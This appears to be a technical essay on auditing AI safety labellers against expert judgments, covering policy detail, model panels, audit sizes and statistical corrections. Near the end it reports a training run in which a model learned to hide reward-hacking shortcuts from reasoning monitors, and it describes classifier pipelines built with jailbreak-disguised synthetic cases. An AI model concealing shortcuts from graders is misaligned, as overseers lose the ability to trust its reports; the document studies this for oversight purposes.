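In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco tested how much the detail of a policy matters. They compared one-paragraph definitions of harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech with much longer documents. The harassment document has over 300 lines and contains required elements, decision rules, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples.

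Six language models labelled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations per category, once with the paragraph and once with the full document. The table shows how often four of them disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether there was harmful intent. The figures are disagreements per 1,000 conversations, weighted to match ordinary traffic.

| Model | Harassment: paragraph → full | Non-violent crime: paragraph → full | Hate speech: paragraph → full |
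|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |

The largest drop, for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment, is 57-fold. Berlin and Swanda credit the explicit exclusions, such as those for fiction with no real target, hostility towards the AI, and security questions with legitimate uses. When given only a paragraph, each model had classified these cases by its own default.

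Part of the drop in disagreement may be arithmetic, because exclusions also narrow a category. Suppose two models each flag 30 conversations in 1,000, with 20 in common, so they disagree on 20. If under a narrower policy they each flag 3, with 2 in common, they disagree on only 2. Disagreement falls tenfold, but kappa barely changes, from 0.66 to 0.67.

Models that agree with one another may still disagree with the experts. Berlin and Swanda came closest to testing this, using 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Human annotators labelled the conversations using the same full documents. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 matched the annotators best when it had the full document. But three of the annotators disagreed among themselves on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models. For harassment, the gap was much smaller, at 43 and 38.

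Most annotators chose a different intent label from most models in 91 cases. Berlin and Swanda found two recurring mistakes by the annotators. Some chose a single category when several applied, and some flagged shocking content, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules.

This makes sense if the document is the standard. But a specialist in violence might want to see a death threat with no identifiable target. If so, the annotators were closer to expert intent, and the models were consistently applying a bad rule. The model's criteria for harm can also get into the document. In Berlin and Swanda's process, an AI drafts the revisions and a person accepts, rejects or redirects them, and they admit that some of its suggestions mislead reviewers.

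A longer policy also helps only if the model can apply it. In 93 percent of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not, typically because Nano flagged a keyword despite an exclusion that covered it. The strongest models disagreed mostly when two rules conflicted, for instance when a slur appeared in an educational text, and the verdict depended on how readily the model inferred bad intent from the user. Berlin and Swanda had tried to fix this by giving each policy a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models interpreted the levels differently.

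### Examples in the prompt

Experts can often recognise a borderline case more easily than they can write a rule for it, so developers add labelled examples to the policy. This takes few labels, but the model has to infer which feature of each example mattered to the expert. If every unsafe example contains a threat against a named person, the model may flag threats, names, or both. What it has already learned about harm will strongly influence which features it uses.

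Few experiments vary the number of expert examples and measure agreement with experts. The nearest comparison is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which compared prompts with no examples, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, prompts with 32 examples, and fine-tuned classifiers. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked the most attacks and added the least computation. However, the 32 examples came from the classifiers' training set, and the score counted blocked attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how many expert examples a labeller needs. Berlin and Swanda included worked examples in their documents but didn't test the documents without the examples.

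A developer can run the missing experiment by keeping the policy fixed, giving the model 0, 8 and then 32 expert examples, and scoring each version on the same audit set. With 200 audit cases, half of them harmful, a kappa of about 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 0.10, so the test would reveal a large benefit from examples but could easily miss a small one.

### Fine-tuning on expert labels

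OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement fine-tuning, rewarding the model when its labels under written policies matched those of human experts. This is meant to teach the model how to apply policies in general. The other option is to fine-tune a model on the expert seed labels for one policy, as Krause and Chang did with ads at Google. They tested two small models, and only the larger one did better than the same model trained on crowd labels.

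Fine-tuning on one task can work very well with enough labels. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working directly from the policy. It suggests using such classifiers for more complex risks. But few expert panels could supply that many labels, and a few hundred may not give the same advantage.

Seeds also correct the model only where it disagrees with the experts. If it already agrees with them on 90 percent of 300 seeds, only 30 correct it. If those 30 cover six kinds of case, the model has an average of five examples of each from which to learn how the experts' judgments differ from its own. It may also learn a shortcut that happens to fit them, like the image-size rule that matched most of the MSSBench labels. Fine-tuning may leave the model's judgments of harm largely unchanged on kinds of case where no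 seed corrects it.

Active learning can produce more corrections from the same number of labels, but, as described earlier, it can miss whole kinds of harm.

### Synthetic cases from written rules

A large language model is often too slow or expensive to label every message. Developers can instead use one to write training cases for a smaller classifier. Sharma and colleagues did this in five steps:

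1. They wrote lists of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmless list included explaining high-school chemistry, and the harmful list included acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without the usual safety training wrote questions for each kind, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals.
3. They translated and paraphrased these cases, disguised some of them with known tricks for evading safeguards, and had a model invent further attacks.
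4. They fine-tuned a smaller language model on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless messages.
5. They set the cut-off scores to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits.

Their improved version blocked 95 percent of attacks of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14 percent for the chatbot alone. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the classifiers increased computing by 23.7 percent. Language models also wrote the scoring guides for the attacks and did the grading. These results show that the system resists attacks with tolerable increases in refusals and computing, but no chemist checked whether the labels were right.

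In a process like this, a case usually gets its label from the rule the model was given when writing it. If the model is asked for a harmful question but writes one that any textbook answers, the classifier still learns to treat it as harmful. Anthropic gives the example of rules that allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class. Much of chemistry lies between the two, and where the rules don't cover it, the model that writes the cases in effect decides which of it counts as harmful.

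A detailed list of permitted content reduces this problem. Sharma and colleagues call such a list essential for limiting needless refusals, and they greatly expanded theirs for the improved version. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), another classifier built from written rules, also lists legitimate contexts such as journalism and support for victims. Its training data includes generated harmless cases that share their topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent. This should help with pairs like the two questions about tracking a partner's phone, if the generated cases resemble what victims and stalkers write.

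Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a closer example of extending expert judgments. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year testing Claude for dangerous answers, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier. The NNSA confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic used the agency's feedback to make further changes.

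Anthropic reports that in this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been harmful. Anthropic says only that the test used hundreds of prompts. If it used 300, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent could still have raised no false alarms on them.

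The classifier did raise false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic still considers the classifier effective, and it caught test attacks by staff who didn't know it was running. But the company concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data. Test prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless don't cover those grey areas, and neither do seeds that experts chose because they were easy.

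### Four judges and two clinicians

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) compared language models directly with clinicians. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations. Four models then answered each conversation, for a total of 200 answers. A good answer would acknowledge the missing information, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question, while a bad one would give confident advice as if nothing were missing.

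The same four models judged all the answers. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written each one or how the models had judged it. The two clinicians agreed on 74 percent of these, for a kappa of 0.47. One accepted 52 percent and the other 70 percent.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Compared with the stricter clinician | Compared with the more lenient clinician |
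|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four models were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. How much too lenient the models were therefore depends on which clinician sets the standard, and a kappa of 0.47 does not determine which one should.

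A model can also match a clinician's total without matching the individual verdicts, so comparing only totals can make the model look like a better substitute than it is. Gemini and the more lenient clinician accepted almost the same share of answers but disagreed on 15 of the 50, with a kappa of 0.27. Gemini accepted 8 answers that the clinician rejected and rejected 7 that the clinician accepted.

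The study is small, and the automatic deletions were crude. Of the 33 distinct messages behind the 50 answers, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. But the crude deletions probably don't explain the leniency. Afrasyab identified 28 answers to clinical questions where relevant information was missing, and for these the gap between the models' average and the majority of the three human raters was 29 points, compared with 21 points for all 50.

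The leniency may arise partly because omissions are hard to notice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* describes a reading of a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, in which the model often failed to object to missing warnings even though the instructions asked about warnings. It was better at recognising suitable content than at noticing omissions.

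Models may also favour their own answers. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it labelled 14 percent of its own answers overconfident, which ranked it second among the four models. The other three judges put its rate at 30 percent, which ranked it third. Part of this 16-point gap reflects GPT-5.5's leniency towards every model. Adjusting for that leaves a gap of about 10 points, which could be chance with so few answers. The evidence for some favouritism was stronger across all four models together. In any case, a developer shouldn't use a model as the sole judge of its own answers.

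### Why a unanimous panel can be wrong

To offset the quirks of single models, many developers have several models label each case and use the majority label. As with votes among experts, this removes most independent errors but none that all the voters share. A unanimous label can still be wrong if some feature of the case misleads every model. Models trained on much the same text and given the same ambiguous policy are likely to share some errors.

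Afrasyab's figures make it possible to estimate how often this happened. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 answers. Of those 24, GPT-5.5 accepted 17, Claude Opus 16, Gemini 12 and Grok 9. If these errors were independent, the number of rejected answers that all four accepted would be about

24 × (17/24) × (16/24) × (12/24) × (9/24) ≈ 2.1

The actual number was 8. With the more lenient clinician as the standard, the same calculation gives 0.9, but the actual number was 5. Mistakes by the clinicians may explain some of the excess, but it appears whichever clinician is the standard. Four votes from this panel provided much less evidence than four independent opinions would have, even though the models came from four different companies.

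The four models unanimously accepted 31 answers. The stricter clinician accepted 74 percent of these and the more lenient one 84 percent. Both clinicians rejected all six answers that the panel unanimously rejected. The panel's unanimous rejections were therefore more reliable than its unanimous approvals, although six cases are very few.

Pooling the votes didn't clearly help either. Accepting any answer that at least two models accepted gave a kappa of 0.30 with the stricter clinician. Requiring all four models to accept it gave 0.56, about the same as Grok alone (0.55). With the more lenient clinician, the unanimity rule scored 0.38 and Grok alone 0.45. The margins of error are wide, so none of these rankings is firm. Requiring unanimity also makes the panel stricter, which would naturally bring it closer to a strict clinician.

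Models agree more easily when the question is simple. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five models sort 3,133 prompts into requests for working code and requests for information. The models mostly had to recognise what kind of output a prompt asked for. Where all five gave a valid answer, their agreement was 0.876 on Fleiss' kappa. Young and Moody argue that models from different companies are unlikely to make the same mistake, but they had no human labels to check this against. Under the instructions, a request for a plan to steal confidential data counts as a request for information. The models' agreement can't show whether security experts would find that distinction useful.

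Other panels hardly agree. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used three open models, with 4, 8 and 27 billion parameters, to judge the effects of a safety patch. The three were unanimous on only 22.4 percent of 275,966 items, while three tossed coins land the same way 25 percent of the time. Some items were multiple-choice questions with more than two possible answers, which makes chance agreement less likely, but the models agreed more often on those than on the open-ended ones. Random errors alone would hardly explain agreement this low, which suggests that the models were applying different standards.

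Han and Takahashi use the majority label and treat the exact size of their results as only a rough guide. The two smaller models agreed with each other on 49.0 percent of items and outvoted the largest model on about 27 percent. In some groups of models, relying on a single judge reversed the patch's measured effect on safety.

When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must differ from the experts. If they disagree on 26 percent of cases, their average error rate must therefore be at least 13 percent. High agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because two models that always agree could both be wrong every time.

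The six models that judged regulated advice disagreed about as often as in this example. They gave the same verdict on whether an English answer was safe 74 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04, which means they agreed no more than they would by chance. At least some of them were therefore unreliable on advice. Alpha was higher for violent and criminal content, at 0.60, but without expert labels this doesn't show that the models' verdicts were correct.

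Berlin and Swanda usefully trace each disagreement between models to an unclear passage in the policy and have a person rule on it. But a developer who sends experts only the cases on which models disagree will miss every error the models share. In Afrasyab's study, those errors would include the eight answers that all four models accepted and the stricter clinician rejected.

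## Checking the extended labels against fresh expert judgments

A developer needs new expert judgments to find errors that every model shares. In an *audit*, experts judge cases that were not used to build the labeller, and the developer compares their judgments with the extended labels.

### How to run an audit

1. Fix the policy, the prompt and the model. Then draw the audit set at random from the cases on which the labels will be used, such as last month's conversations.
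2. Give the experts the policy and the full case, and hide the labeller's verdict.
3. Have at least two experts judge some of the cases independently, and give each expert a few of their own cases a second time.
4. Work out how often the experts agree with one another, and how often the labeller agrees with each of them on the same cases.
5. Break the disagreements down by kind of case, and count missed harms and false alarms separately.

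Cases from elsewhere can be badly misleading, as when four models scored far better on flagged Bluesky posts than on random ones.

The labeller's verdict has to stay hidden from the experts because an expert who sees it will sometimes go along with it. If experts accept three in ten of the labeller's mistakes, a true error rate of 10 percent looks like 7 percent. Asking experts to reconsider only the cases where they disagree with the labeller has a similar effect, because any changed answers can only remove disagreements.

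The audit set also has to be separate from the cases the developer used to tune the prompt. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 cases, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80 percent. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87 percent by luck. With three prompts, the best will score about 83 percent. In both cases, the best prompt will score about 80 percent on fresh cases.

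During tuning, developers often add rulings to the policy for the cases the model got wrong. The next score on those cases then mostly shows that the model can follow a ruling written for them. Near copies of those cases cause the same problem, so all the ads from one template should go into either the tuning set or the audit set, not both. An audit set also becomes a little more like a tuning set each time the developer changes the prompt in response to its results.

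### How many cases an audit needs

The number of harmful cases in the audit set matters most. Suppose the set has 30 and the labeller catches them all. A labeller that misses 10 percent of harmful cases would still catch all 30 about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰), so a miss rate just under 10 percent remains plausible. As a rule of thumb, when an audit finds no misses among n harmful cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/n.

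| Harmful cases in the audit | Random cases needed if 1% are harmful | Highest plausible miss rate if none is missed | Margin of error if 20% are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 10% | ±14 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3% | ±8 points |
| 300 | 30,000 | 1% | ±5 points |

Few expert panels can label 3,000 cases, let alone 30,000. Auditing only the unflagged cases doesn't help much. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, the labeller left 97,220 unflagged, and 200 of those were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain about 2 harmful ones on average, and there is a 13 percent chance that it would contain none.

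If the experts find two, the total number of missed harms could plausibly be from about 24 to 700. Since the labeller caught 800, its sensitivity would be between 53 and 97 percent. If the experts find none, sensitivity could still be as low as 73 percent.

Measuring false alarms takes far fewer expert judgments than measuring misses. About 29 of every 100 flagged conversations are harmful, and checking 100 is enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within about 9 percentage points. Developers who audit only flagged conversations can therefore learn a lot about the labeller's false alarms, but they learn nothing about the harmful conversations it misses.

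Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off makes the estimate of missed harms somewhat more accurate. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed harms are among the 5,000 unflagged conversations with the highest risk scores. If the experts label 500 of these and 500 of the rest, they will find about 15 missed harms instead of 2. But the typical error in the estimated total falls only from about 140 to about 100, because each miss found among the low-scoring conversations counts as 184 in the estimate. Harms that the AI confidently labels safe are therefore the hardest errors to count.

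A developer who only wants to know how well a labeller agrees with people can sometimes use fewer human labels. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of the cases and measures how well the labeller agrees with other language models on each. People then label the subset on which that agreement is closest to the agreement on the whole pool. Compared with random selection, this reduced the average error by 18.7 percent and the number of labels needed by 32.5 percent.

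The reduction in labels depends on the other models' verdicts being a reasonable guide to people's. Unell and colleagues tested the method on graded qualities of texts such as stories and medical summaries. If all the models miss a rare harm, the subset would look representative but contain hardly any examples of it. In a safety audit, needing a third fewer labels would not justify that risk.

### What a target kappa can and cannot show

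Developers often set a target for kappa in advance, such as 0.8. Reaching it shows good overall agreement on the audited cases, but kappa doesn't distinguish missed harms from false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 cases are harmful, a labeller that misses 40 of them and raises no false alarms has a kappa of 0.73. A labeller that catches all 100 but also flags 62 harmless cases has the same kappa, though a crisis service would much prefer the second labeller.

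The same kappa can also correspond to very different rates of agreement. In *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), two AI judges decided whether other models had refused to help with scientific misconduct. The judges agreed on 99.0 percent of answers to harmless requests and 92.4 percent of answers to covertly worded harmful ones. But kappa was lower for the harmless requests (0.820 compared with 0.846) because nearly all those answers had the same label.

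A fixed target also doesn't account for how well the experts agree. Afrasyab's two clinicians disagreed on 26 percent of answers, for a kappa of 0.47. Every time they disagreed, the labeller had to disagree with one of them, so no labeller could have reached 0.8 with both. But if experts agree at 0.9, a labeller at 0.6 is clearly doing worse than another expert would. Agreement between experts is therefore the natural comparison, provided that both figures come from the same cases and that the labeller is compared with individual experts rather than with a majority label, which is easier to match.

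### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test needs at least three annotators, who can be experts, and 50 to 100 cases.

1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each case, count how many of the remaining experts the labeller agrees with, and how many the left-out expert agrees with.
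3. Calculate ρ(labeller), the share of cases on which the labeller does at least as well as the left-out expert, and ρ(expert), the share on which the expert does at least as well as the labeller. Ties count towards both.
4. The labeller beats this expert if ρ(labeller) > ρ(expert) − ε by a statistically significant amount.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The labeller passes if it beats at least half of them.

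The margin ε allows for the labeller's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most.

A margin of 0.2 is generous. Suppose that on 100 cases the labeller ties with the left-out expert on 80, does worse on 15 and better on 5. Then ρ(labeller) is 0.85 and ρ(expert) is 0.95. Subtracting the margin from ρ(expert) gives 0.75, and 0.85 is significantly above that. If the same holds for all three experts, the labeller passes, even though it did worse than each expert three times as often as it did better.

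The margin matters even more when harm is rare. Suppose three experts agree that 10 of 100 cases are harmful and the other 90 are harmless, and the labeller calls everything harmless. It ties on 90 cases and loses on 10, so ρ(labeller) is 0.90 and ρ(expert) is 1.00, and it passes. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels. Anyone testing safety labels should use a version like this, or at least run the test separately on the cases that most experts consider harmful.

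Their results also show why the breakdown by kind of case is necessary. In one dataset, four experts rated ten aspects of the emotional support that language models gave to queer youth. All six models tested, which were from 2024, passed on sensitivity. Only one or two models passed on each of five other aspects, and none passed on the remaining four.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for cases that different people have labelled. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the labeller's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The labeller passes if alpha reliably falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement. If experts agree at 0.70, for example, alpha may fall to 0.67. The labeller that called everything harmless would fail this version, because alpha may not fall at all when the experts are unanimous.

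Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed the test, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. About 100 cases were often enough for the test. On DICES, a chatbot-safety dataset where human agreement was only 0.20, swapping in the model's label lowered agreement for ten of eleven models. One image dataset came with correct answers, which allowed a direct check. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 versions that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate versions did.

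Passing the test means little if people barely agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Of the eight factors that Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated, only active listening, at 0.209, would meet that threshold. Neither test can detect a mistake that the experts and the labeller share.

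### Three audits from 2026

Three recent audits show how much depends on the details. The figures are kappas.

| Audit | Cases labelled by people | Cases labelled by two or more people | People with one another | Labeller with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | 997 | 997 | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.86 and 0.87 |
| Au and Noronha | 152 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Alnasser and colleagues | 320 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

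Meguimtsop and colleagues ran the largest audit. Agreement between their two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, was 0.942 on 20,548 answers. Three people then labelled a sample with about 200 answers for each of five ways of wording the request. Meguimtsop and colleagues don't describe these three as experts.

| Wording of the request | Judges with each other | People with one another | GPT-5.5 with people | Claude Opus 4.7 with people |
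|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 0.875 | 0.618 | 0.616 | 0.594 |
| Overt | 0.937 | 0.898 | 0.858 | 0.908 |
| Covert | 0.846 | 0.657 | 0.545 | 0.527 |
| Most covert | 0.919 | 0.898 | 0.910 | 0.934 |
| Harmless | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.792 |

On covert requests, the judges still agreed closely with each other but agreed much less with people. Checking only the agreement between the judges would have revealed little of this problem.

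Covertness alone can't explain the lower agreement, since agreement was very high on the most covert requests. The form of the request is a more likely explanation. The most overt requests often ask whether something is acceptable, and the covert ones ask how to present a result, so the answers contain advice that could count as help or as a warning. The overt and most covert requests ask for a finished product, such as a table row, and it is easier to see whether the model supplied one.

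The overall kappas also somewhat overstate agreement. Harmless requests had their own pair of labels, and the published figures imply chance agreement of only about 36 percent, which suggests that the calculation pooled all four labels. Pooling raises kappa here because the request determined which pair applied, so nobody could confuse the two pairs. GPT-5.5's kappa averages 0.76 across the five wordings, compared with 0.857 overall.

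The direction of the disagreements matters too. By GPT-5.5's labels, models refused 45 percent of covert requests, but those labels differed from people's on 22 percent of the sampled answers. If all the disagreements were in the same direction, the refusal rate by people's labels would be about 23 percent or about 68 percent.

In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether models gave up a position when a user challenged it with philosophical arguments. The judge scored each answer 0 for holding firm, 1 for partly giving in and 2 for giving in completely. Two people also labelled 30 of the answers. Their agreement was 0.395 with each other and 0.405 to 0.469 with the judge. Au and Noronha conclude that the main problem is ambiguity near the boundary rather than a systematic failure of the judge.

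Au and Noronha may be right, but 30 cases are too few to show it. The margin of error on the kappa of 0.395 is about 0.33 either way, so people might hardly agree with one another or agree quite well. A judge that consistently leaned towards "partly gave in" could also produce the same kappas. Au and Noronha note that severe disagreements, where the judge gave a 0 and a person a 2 or the reverse, made up only 2.6 percent of the 152 answers. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because their main result counts every score of 1 or 2 as giving in, and about three in five of all disagreements were between a 0 and one of those scores.

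The audit is good enough to support the largest differences between models, such as one giving in on 23 percent of answers and another on 87 percent, but not a ranking of two models at 56 and 61 percent.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how models reply when users dispute their answers. A language model labelled 32,340 replies on four questions, such as whether the reply kept the original claim. One expert labelled 320 of these, and a second expert labelled 100 of those 320 without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. Overall, agreement was 0.67 between model and expert and 0.58 between the two experts.

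The two figures come from different sets of replies, so they don't show that the labeller is better than an expert. On whether the original claim was maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced, the labeller's agreement with the expert was 0.52 and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.54. Alnasser and colleagues take this as a sign that the distinction itself is difficult.

The two experts gave the same answer on 69 of the 100 replies, and the labeller matched that answer on only 31 of the 69 (44.9 percent). Even if it had matched the original expert on all 31 replies where the two disagreed, its total would be 62 out of 100, well below its 70.9 percent on the full 320. So the labeller did unusually badly on the 100 replies where a comparison with human agreement was possible. When the only options were kept or dropped, it matched the experts' shared answer 85.2 percent of the time,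 so the labels are much more reliable for that simpler question.

### When to audit again

An audit applies to one policy, one labeller and one stream of cases. When the policy changes, the old audit labels only record how experts applied the previous version. Experts don't need to relabel everything, but they should review the cases the change might affect and a random sample of the rest, since rewording one rule can change how a model applies another.

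The experts' standards can also change while the written policy stays the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners as they graded AI outputs and found that grading led them to revise the criteria they were using. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

Experts' standards may shift as they label a seed set, so case 10 and case 290 may be labelled by different standards. The experts usually label the audit set later still, so some of the labeller's apparent errors may come from correctly following a standard that the experts have since dropped. Giving the experts some of their earliest cases again at the end will show whether their standards have changed. If they have, the experts should write down the new criteria and relabel the early cases, or the labeller will learn a mixture of the old and new standards.

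Checking a new model version takes less work, because the developer can run it on the existing audit set. Even models from the same company can differ a lot. On DICES, agreement was 0.14 when Gemini 3.1 Pro's label replaced one human label, but only 0.06 when Gemini 3.7 Flash's did. The developer should also run both versions on recent traffic and send experts a sample of the cases where they differ. If the versions differ on 2,000 of 100,000 conversations, expert labels for 100 of those 2,000 will show fairly well which version is closer to the experts, but won't show the errors both versions share.

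New content is harder to notice. The share of flagged cases is a poor warning sign. In the earlier example, it barely changed when harm became almost seven times rarer. Checking a small random sample every month will reveal a large change in the errors but will probably miss a rare new harm. Experts should also review cases unlike those in the existing audit set, much as Pinterest does when it adds cases to its own set.

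A new audit is most needed when a developer trains a system to satisfy the labels. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers, of which the labeller catches 800. Training then removes 90 percent of the harmful answers that the labeller catches and none of those it misses. The labeller catches only 80 of the 280 that remain, so its sensitivity has fallen from 80 to 29 percent even though the labeller itself hasn't changed. The number of harmful answers it flags has fallen by 90 percent, but the total number of harmful answers has fallen by only 72 percent.

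Training can also make hidden shortcuts more common, where a shortcut means satisfying the grader without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised signs of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

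If shortcuts increased by the same 26 percent as those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Anyone who labelled only the reasoning would have reported a modest improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

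An audit after such training should use the trained system's own outputs, and the experts should examine the finished work as well as what the labeller sees. The developer must also keep the experts' verdicts out of the next round of training. Otherwise, it will need another audit set to find out what the system has learned to hide.

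## Estimating how common harm is from imperfect labels

An audit also lets a developer estimate the harm rate, which regulators and the public often want to know. Counting flags alone gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 2.78 percent, although only 1 percent are harmful. The figure also looks precise, because its *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the average it would have over many samples, is only 0.05 percentage points. About 95 percent of estimates fall within two standard errors of that average, so a developer would report a range of roughly 2.7 to 2.9 percent, well above the true rate of 1 percent.

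The same thing happens with real data. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two language models judged which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. For three of the six combinations of judge and chatbots, the 90 percent interval around the raw count missed the true rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

### Correcting the count with sensitivity and specificity

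If the developer knows the labeller's error rates, simple algebra recovers the harm rate. The share flagged is

share flagged = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the harm rate gives

harm rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI labellers. In the example, the correction gives (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.01, which is the true rate.

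But the developer has to estimate the error rates, and a small mistake about specificity makes the result badly wrong. With a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.98, the estimated harm rate is −0.29 percent, which is impossible. With 0.99, it is 2.25 percent. A mistake about sensitivity changes the result much less. Sensitivities of 0.70 and 0.90 give 1.15 and 0.89 percent. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 99 percent of conversations that are harmless. A one-point mistake in it changes the number of false alarms to subtract by about 1,000, roughly as many as there are harmful conversations.

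An audit of 500 random conversations can easily be off by that much. It contains about 495 harmless conversations, of which the labeller wrongly flags about 10. By chance alone, about one audit in seven will find 5 or fewer of these errors, or 15 or more. Counts of 5 and 15 give estimated specificities of 0.99 and 0.97. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.83 percentage points, nearly as large as the harm rate itself.

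The developer could simply ignore the labeller and report the share of the 500 conversations that the experts judged harmful. The standard error would then be

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 500) = 0.0044

or 0.44 points, about half as large. Lee and colleagues give a condition for when the corrected count is better than expert labels alone. At a harm rate of 1 percent, a labeller with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be above 99 percent. The condition is much easier to meet when the trait is about as common as its absence. Even so, none of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots met it, though one judge did on an easier benchmark.

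### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the audit is to measure how far the labeller's count is off and subtract the difference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a harm rate, it is

estimate = share flagged in the whole pool − (share flagged in the audit − share harmful in the audit)

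The part in brackets is the labeller's average error on the audit set. If the experts find 5 harmful conversations among 500 and the labeller flags 14, the average error is (14 − 5)/500, or 1.8 percentage points, and the estimate is 2.78 − 1.80 = 0.98 percent. Survey statisticians have long called this formula the difference estimator. It is correct on average however bad the labeller is, because a labeller that flags too many conversations overall also flags too many in the audit, and the formula subtracts that excess.

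Its variance, the square of the standard error, has one part for each source of chance:

variance = V(flag − expert verdict) / audit size + V(flag) / pool size

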